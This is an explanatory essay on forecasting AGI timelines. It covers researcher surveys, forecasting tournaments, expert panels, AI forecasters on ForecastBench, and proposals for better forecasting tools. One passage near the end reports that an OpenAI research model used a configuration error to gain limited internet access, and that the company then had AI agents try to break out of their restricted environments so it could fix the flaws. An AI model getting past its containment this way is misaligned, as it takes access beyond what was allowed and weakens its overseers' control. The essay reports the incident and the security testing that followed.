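Grace's reply is strongest on the survey's questions about risk. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

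There is less evidence about bias in the dates. People who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. Correcting for this would move the combined date earlier. Women were about 66% as likely to reply, though they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. These checks cover only traits that the team could look up, so they can't show whether people who expect rapid progress were more eager to reply or too busy to do so.

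According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey think it probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Staff at these companies see the newest models first, but they also have a financial interest in AI and may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

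### What surveys can still measure

A survey can show how much researchers disagree if it reports more than a median. Using his combined measure of full automation, Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of it happening by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The published graphs instead show a narrow 95% confidence interval around the average. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, but readers can easily mistake its narrowness for agreement among researchers.

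Respondents are especially divided on the automation of all occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. A median summarizes such divided opinion poorly because it can change a lot when a few people move from one group to the other. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points from the combined forecast, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of a single year.

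Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In the poll, 22% said AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, while 52% of all respondents thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the answers show that researchers given the same definition can still disagree about whether AI has met it.

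Surveys can also track how opinion changes, as long as the wording stays the same. The fixed-years version may always give later dates than the other, but a constant bias largely cancels out when comparing surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be chance. The four new venues don't seem to explain it, since their authors held similar opinions to those from the original two. Not every answer changed, however. In both years the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing its own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

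Comparing different surveys is riskier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, ten to twenty years earlier than the first AI Impacts survey. This gap doesn't show that researchers had moved their forecasts later by 2016, because Müller and Bostrom polled different people and used a less demanding definition, under which machines had to do only most human professions as well as a typical person.

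Even when the question wording stays the same, changes in forecasts tend to follow events. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Surveys that question the same experts repeatedly, like the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, can record such a change sooner. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest results, long enough for several generations of models to come out.

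## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Organisers of forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms ask about events whose outcomes they can check, whereas people who run surveys rarely check whether respondents were right. Each question has a *resolution rule*, which states what will count as a yes and who or what decides. Forecasters can usually revise their probabilities as news arrives, and most organisers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. Organisers also combine the individual forecasts into one figure, often the median.

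Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If each of n forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the average forecast has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging 100 people's forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of one person's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 71% if the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5. Adding more people barely helps in the correlated case. If forecasters share a wrong assumption about the pace of AI, averaging therefore leaves most of their error in place, however many of them there are.

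The best-known participants are superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of an already self-selected group. The paper also warns that clear-cut tournament questions leave out much of the messiness of real decisions.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The MATH benchmark consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tests video recognition, and the fourth tests how well a model classifies images altered to fool it. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool for each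 benchmark.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Resistance to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters had not expected it to reach 50% until 2025. They overestimated progress only on the test that used altered images.

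The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too high. The choice of closing date can make a forecast look far better or worse than the reasoning behind it, especially when progress comes in jumps.

Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023. He had registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and both outcomes fell comfortably within his distributions. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt thought combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

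The rules also affected which scores counted. A variant of the system that scored 69.6% did about ten points better, but it did not count because its developers had trained it on data the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. One commenter argued that this should not count either, because the benchmark is meant to be done without a calculator, but conceded that Steinhardt's version of the question might not include that restriction.

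Steinhardt ranked the prediction platform Metaculus level with himself on the two benchmarks, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The 2022 tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he judged its participants against Metaculus's forecasts for 2024. This method favored Metaculus over them, but it did not determine the order of experts and superforecasters, and later results supported that order.

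### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Prizes rewarded accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

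By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
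| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

QuALITY tests how well models understand long texts. Scored as yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have average Brier scores of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. All four results depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so one mistaken view of that progress could have caused all four misses.

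The superforecasters erred partly because they failed to notice progress that had already happened. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, according to Steinhardt. A model called Minerva had reached 50% around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off both times, so their better record on AI may reflect a general expectation of fast technological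 progress as much as knowledge of AI.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula. This is a demanding comparison for a forecasting tool, since extending a trend takes almost no effort.

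### A better year for forecasters

A 2025 contest produced much better forecasts of benchmark scores. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and X followers, to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
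|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

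These forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and much too little on Cybench. Some had thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because evidence of hacking ability invites scrutiny. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were probably more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have produced a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

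One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasiveness from medium to high. It became impossible to score when the company dropped that category from its risk framework in April 2025.

The group's accurate benchmark forecasts weaken the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. But half the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than most researchers do, so their forecasts may have been accurate because they expected fast progress and AI happened to advance quickly in 2025.

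Company leaders have made bolder predictions, some of which look too early. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes Elon Musk as saying in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Few people would say that happened, but Musk can argue that it did because his prediction had no resolution rule.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel, known as LEAP, began in June 2025 and sends the same people new questions every month. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Participants explain their forecasts, and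 the explanations from the first three rounds total 1.7 million words.

Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups question by question, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, close to the 5% expected by chance. Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

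Most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes years away, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

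A reader pointed out that this apparent error of nearly five years was measured on a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models each solved one, though together they solved three. With so few problems, each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points, so the jump in the score exaggerates the improvement in ability.

In April and May 2026, experts forecast that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, while superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the growth that experts expected by December had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey opening.

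Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year implies a doubling about every 216 days, very close to METR's original long-run estimate of 207 days. If the forecast had used the doubling time of 131 days that METR has measured since 2023, it would have been about 5.8 hours. The median expert therefore expected growth to fall back to its older, slower rate. As with Todd's forecasts, much of the likely error comes from the choice between a long and a short trend.

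Experts may also have underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath. In 2025, only 23% expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

### Deciding whether AGI has arrived

Resolution rules work well for test scores, but for AGI, organisers have to choose who or what will settle the question, and their choices have varied widely.

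| Question | What settles it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | a fixed list of tests | median of August 2028 |
| XPT, AGI by 2030 | the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | superforecasters 1%, experts 9% |
| LEAP, AGI before 2100 | most panel members agree that AGI exists | median of 2050, if it happens |

The easier of Metaculus's two AGI questions requires one AI system to pass a Turing-style conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stricter question adds a robotics task, assembling a model car. Neither list closely matches the ordinary meaning of AGI, which is about work. A system could pass every test on the easier list and still do accounting poorly. The question could also stay open after an AI did most office work, if nobody tested it on the video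 game.

LEAP's definition is closer to the ordinary meaning and much more demanding. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that matched the average worker in every office job would not qualify, nor would one that fell short in just one of these occupations.

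The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' 2050 date assumes that this happens, as do their 25% and 75% points of 2039 and 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century moves the 50% date to about 2057, a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate questions. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same assumption. Both groups' dates are later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042 for machines that can do every task, even though LEAP leaves out physical work.

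If a panel's vote decides the outcome, forecasters can be asked about things that no test measures, but they then have to predict what the panel will think. Their forecasts can also be misread. In an early round, the institute asked what share of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report.

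### What a changing forecast reveals

Questions about distant milestones can be informative before they resolve, because a good forecast should not move in a predictable direction. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives an event. If the forecaster uses all the available evidence, then

p today = expected value of p tomorrow.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance but expects to say 50% next month. They already have a reason to believe 50%, so they should say it now. If they instead expect a new model's test results to move the figure to 60% or 20%, with equal chances, 40% is right for now. They know the change will be large, but they can't know its direction.

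The total movement in a forecast should also be limited. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the squared changes in the forecast, added up until the question resolves, should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a question that starts at 30%, this is 0.21, equivalent to 21 monthly changes of ten percentage points. Much larger totals, averaged across many questions, would show that forecasters overreact to news. A single question can't show this, because even a perfect forecaster's probability will sometimes move much more than average.

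Median dates need more care than probabilities because they move even when there is no news. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI went from April 2027 to August 2028 within a year, a delay of 16 months. If the forecasters had thought the milestone equally likely to arrive in any year that began without it, the median would have moved 12 months later just because a year had passed. Only about four months of the delay would then need another explanation. More of it would need explaining if they had expected the chance to rise each year, because the passage of time would then have moved the median less.

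The move came while AI was improving quickly, so it may reflect the tests more than AI progress. Forecasters may have concluded that nobody was likely to run the full list of tests soon. Over the longer term, Metaculus forecasts moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues say that by 2025 its AGI forecasts had dropped from about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that include robotics.

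A long run of changes to a forecast in one direction suggests an error but does not prove one, because several surprises can push it the same way by chance. The evidence of error is stronger when forecasters could have seen the pattern. Hypermind's participants underestimated MMLU scores in 2022 and again in 2023, after Steinhardt had published their first miss.

LEAP can test for this better than most platforms because it asks the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, superforecasters and experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. One revision is consistent with good forecasting, but if superforecasters keep revising upwards towards the experts' earlier answers, they could improve their forecasts by making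 those revisions sooner.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with people at forecasting. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench, a benchmark that measures AI forecasting on a standard set of questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, an October 2025 piece about the benchmark, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two.

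By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. This system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were each statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

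Half of the overall score comes from questions that the organisers generate automatically from data series such as share prices. Answering these involves looking up data and base rates, which suits AI systems well. The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, which more often involve one-off events. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on those questions.

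"Indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time spans. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute shares the concern about the 2024 data and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

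Results on Metaculus are less favourable. In May 2026 the best AI systems were approaching the combined forecast of its ordinary users but remained far behind its professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Earlier, Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the crowd but did clearly worse than experts. The evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters therefore comes largely from ForecastBench.

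Earlier claims about AI forecasters are a reason for caution. Researchers often test these systems on past questions, and a search can return an article written after the event, which can reveal the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews one system that seemed to beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, but only after its developers statistically adjusted its forecasts and not the crowd's. An informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result.

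### From short questions to distant ones

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, so relying on them for AGI dates assumes that their skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. The XPT provided a first test of this assumption by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views about the rest of the century.

The institute found no meaningful link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Short-run accuracy gave no good reason to prefer either figure.

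The test was weak, though, because differences in accuracy between the groups were small and 38 questions measure an individual's skill only roughly. It could easily have missed a modest link. People who disagree about the distant future also often agree about the next few years, and when two people give the same probability, the outcome can't show whose view of the future is better. In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, a finding that a reader quotes in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

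The same difficulty arose in AI Digest's contest, where participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts but were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can also forecast benchmark scores accurately and still expect AGI to take decades because they doubt that high scores reflect much ability to do real work, and more benchmark questions would do little to settle that disagreement.

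For questions that resolve after 2030, the XPT used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. It produces scores immediately, and these tend to correlate with short-run accuracy, but nobody knows whether they correlate with long-run accuracy. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters scored higher only because they predicted other superforecasters better, perhaps because they belong to a small community that discusses forecasts a lot. The method could therefore reward familiarity with a group's opinions, even when those opinions are wrong.

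The choice of participants also affects the long-term forecasts. About half the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement particularly concerned with risks from AI. Months of discussion between the two groups changed few minds. Some participants blamed the format, in which feedback from teammates could take more than a week to arrive.

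Many of the XPT's medium-term questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters' forecast of 1% will have a squared error of 0.98 and the experts' forecast of 9% will have an error of 0.83. If he does not, the errors will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the question will hardly distinguish the two groups' accuracy.

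## What better forecasting tools would require

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, because AGI has not arrived and few of the predicted dates have passed. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call this lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of current tools. They add that benchmarks quickly stop being useful, few outsiders check the most influential models, and people outside the AI companies have little current information about the newest systems.

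### Which signals to trust

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about AI timelines for robustness.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | More compute doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
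| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | New designs or training methods could break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Sarma and colleagues rated how consistent and independent each signal is, and they say the ratings don't measure accuracy for specific dates. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that a signal predicts AGI accurately. Training compute, for example, has grown steadily for years, but that growth doesn't show how much compute AGI needs.

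The high rating for the movement of forecasts is debatable. Surveys, prediction platforms and compute models use different methods, but the people behind them all saw the same new AI systems released. Their agreement is good evidence that the old dates were too late, but much weaker evidence that the new ones are right.

There is also reason to treat the review with some caution. Sarma and colleagues disclose that they directed language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to draft most of the text, which they then checked and revised. They found invented papers and misattributed quotes in the drafts, so each co-author checked every reference. The review still contains at least one old mistake, Armstrong and Sotala's faulty comparison of experts with laypeople.

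Investment gets a high rating because companies lose money if their expectations are wrong. Sarma and colleagues put spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

The size of an investment doesn't show how likely the investor thinks success is. Spending $100 billion breaks even on average with a 50% chance of a $200 billion return, but also with a 5% chance of a $2 trillion return. Fear of losing to a rival can justify spending at even lower odds. The companies that invest most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their budgets and forecasts are not independent evidence. Investment is more useful as an input to models of compute, because it pays for the chips.

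### Whether a one-time event can have a track record

AGI will arrive at most once, but forecasters can still establish a method's track record by testing it on other events. Farmer and Lafond could estimate how far off their predicted date for solar power matching the cost of a competing power source might be, because they had tested their rule on many other technologies.

AI forecasters can build a similar record by predicting nearer milestones. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The organisers scored forecasters on many questions and identified people and methods that clearly beat simple baselines.

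Skill at forecasting short-range questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Another record benchmark score would also do little to resolve the disagreement between people who think scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and people who doubt it.

Sarma and colleagues expect more evidence from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for scaling will be stronger if the resulting models handle unfamiliar tasks, questions of cause and effect, and long problems with many steps well, and weaker if they remain unreliable. The results would help to predict when AGI will arrive, but nobody has yet worked out how to test reliably whether a model is generalising or recombining what it has seen.

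### Breakthroughs without warning

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people can rarely predict when a major development will happen more than a year or two in advance. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

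Yudkowsky's explanation is that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. The people who know the most determine when the breakthrough comes, so everyone else tends to overestimate how far off it is.

Two famous misses can't show how often such forecasts fail, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that other people correctly said flight was decades away. The forecasts he cites were also personal impressions, not extrapolations of a measured trend. He mainly complained that AI experts had no model of progress.

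Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% to 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, where the best result was then 50% to 60%. Within months, a new result on that test reached as much as 70%.

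This complaint is somewhat weaker now that forecasters routinely publish models and two-year predictions. AI has also improved mostly through methods whose progress people can measure. The complaint still holds for anyone who thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

An event's probability can be useful even when its date is unpredictable. A commenter on the essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so the player gets no warning. But the player knows there is a 64% chance of a 1 in the next 20 rolls, and could confirm this by playing many times. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for AGI. Forecasters have to estimate the rate of breakthroughs from other fields or from earlier AI research, and the estimate depends on which cases they count.

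The essay's title refers to a separate claim, that no event will persuade everyone that AGI is near. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. A fire alarm works because people who hear it know that nobody will think them foolish for leaving.

He expects every sign of AGI to remain open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, part of what people learned was that chess was easier than they had thought. He also suggested that people might not feel free to say AGI was perhaps ten years off until very shortly before it arrived. By 2025, Metaculus forecasters put it about five years away. Either AGI is now very close or he misjudged how people would react, and his argument gives no way to tell which.

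### Uneven abilities

AI can write expert-level code and still fail at simple physical reasoning. If its abilities stay this uneven, there may be no single quantity to extrapolate. Sarma and colleagues reply that "AI that matches experts at every task" is still a coherent target. It is hard to know how far away that target is, because an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

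Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by dividing general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. By this definition, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. A straight line through the two scores, plotted by release date, reaches 100% in early 2029. That date means little, because the total can rise quickly while one ability hardly improves, and long-term memory remained a serious weakness in GPT-5.

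Forecasting each ability separately would help. Suppose each of the ten has a 90% chance of reaching human level by a certain date. The chance that all ten do so is 90% if they always advance together but only about 35% if they advance independently. Forecasters therefore also need to know how closely the abilities advance together, and past scores give some evidence of that.

Sarma and colleagues also consider whether the field is too young to have shared standards of evidence. If it is, more data may not settle its disputes. Agreeing on resolution rules in advance would at least commit both sides to the same facts, though it wouldn't remove those disputes.

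### Decisions that change the date

Forecasts can influence the progress they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent to AI, much as Moore's law guided investment in chips, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment. An alarming forecast might also persuade governments to slow AI down, and so turn out wrong.

Companies can also change the pace. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

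METR's trend line doesn't account for such a decision. An eleven-day halt hardly affects a forecast, but a longer one would. On METR's fastest trend, AI takes ten months to go from a 16-hour time horizon to a one-month horizon. If every leading company stopped for six months, that could become 16 months.

Most forecasting models also leave out the cause of the pause. Davidson's model includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research. At OpenAI, greater capability slowed progress, because the company stopped after an AI model was able to get around its restrictions. If such incidents become more common as AI improves, a forecasting model that includes only the speedup will give dates that are too early.

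Forecasters can make their forecasts conditional. They might give one date for AGI if companies keep training at the current pace and another if governments impose a one-year halt. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own choices would change that chance.

Only one of the conditions will come true, so the forecasts for the others can't be scored. Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments are most likely to agree to a halt if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters could therefore consider AGI by 2030 more likely with a treaty than without one, even if they think the treaty itself would delay AGI. Officials who want to know the treaty's effect need to ask what it would change if everything else stayed the same, which can't be determined from a single outcome.

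### Why weather forecasters learn faster

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they can use each error to improve their models. They also have competing research groups, national agencies and decades of experience. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasting is more like early climate projection or pandemic planning, where the important events are too rare for forecasters to correct their models regularly.

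Checking calibration takes many outcomes. If a forecaster gives n independent events a 70% chance each, the share that happens has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points takes about 80 outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain one day in five has 80 outcomes in little more than a year, though the weather on neighbouring days is not fully independent.

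AI forecasters could write 80 questions in a day, but if most of the answers depend on the same few new models, it will take many years to gather as much evidence as 80 independent questions would provide. For forecasts made ten years ahead, even the first outcome takes ten years. Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can also influence what they predict.

### Proposals for better tools

Several groups are already working on parts of the problem.

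| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Who was working on it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate milestones with resolution rules | No resolved AGI forecasts | Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus |
| Published backtests | Unknown error at each distance ahead | Epoch AI, mainly for benchmark trends |
| Independent replication | Unnoticed mistakes in models | Mostly individual researchers and bloggers |
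| Private and regularly refreshed tests | Worn-out benchmarks | Epoch AI, ARC Prize Foundation |
| Longer tasks with measured human times | Time horizons too long to measure | METR |
| Standard reports on research automation | Little outside view of AI companies | OpenAI and METR, in different formats |

Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters could link these milestones into a chain that leads to AGI. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that AI completes month-long software projects by 2028, a 60% chance that it automates most AI research by 2030 if it does, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 if both happen. The chance of AGI by that route is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%.

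If the first milestone arrives on time, the figure rises to 30%. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to explain what remains of the case for 2032. The chain lets forecasters catch mistakes early, but it leaves out other routes to AGI, and its last link still has no track record.

Improving backtests would require better records. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* identifies three problems with the existing data. Few records give both a system's compute and its capabilities, the links between different benchmarks are uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from a small number of sources. The paper proposes keeping all the evidence in one ledger, so that researchers can see which results changed when a benchmark changed and which conclusions depend on a single source.

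Independent replication would catch errors like the bug in the AI 2027 model. Sarma and colleagues also propose teams that look for ways a forecast could fail, and a public comparison of the assumptions in leading models. They name American research agencies as possible funders. For now, much of this work depends on volunteers such as titotal, who may not be available to check the next model.

Money can also compromise the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the Chatbot Arena ranking that was specially tuned and substantially different from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues therefore want the organisations that test and forecast AI to be independent of the companies that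 build it.

A test can become too easy for AI models even if its questions are kept private, so Sarma and colleagues recommend a collection of tests that lose their difficulty at different rates, with permanent funding to replace them. Government institutes could also give officials earlier information than a public ranking does. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has examined some models before their release.

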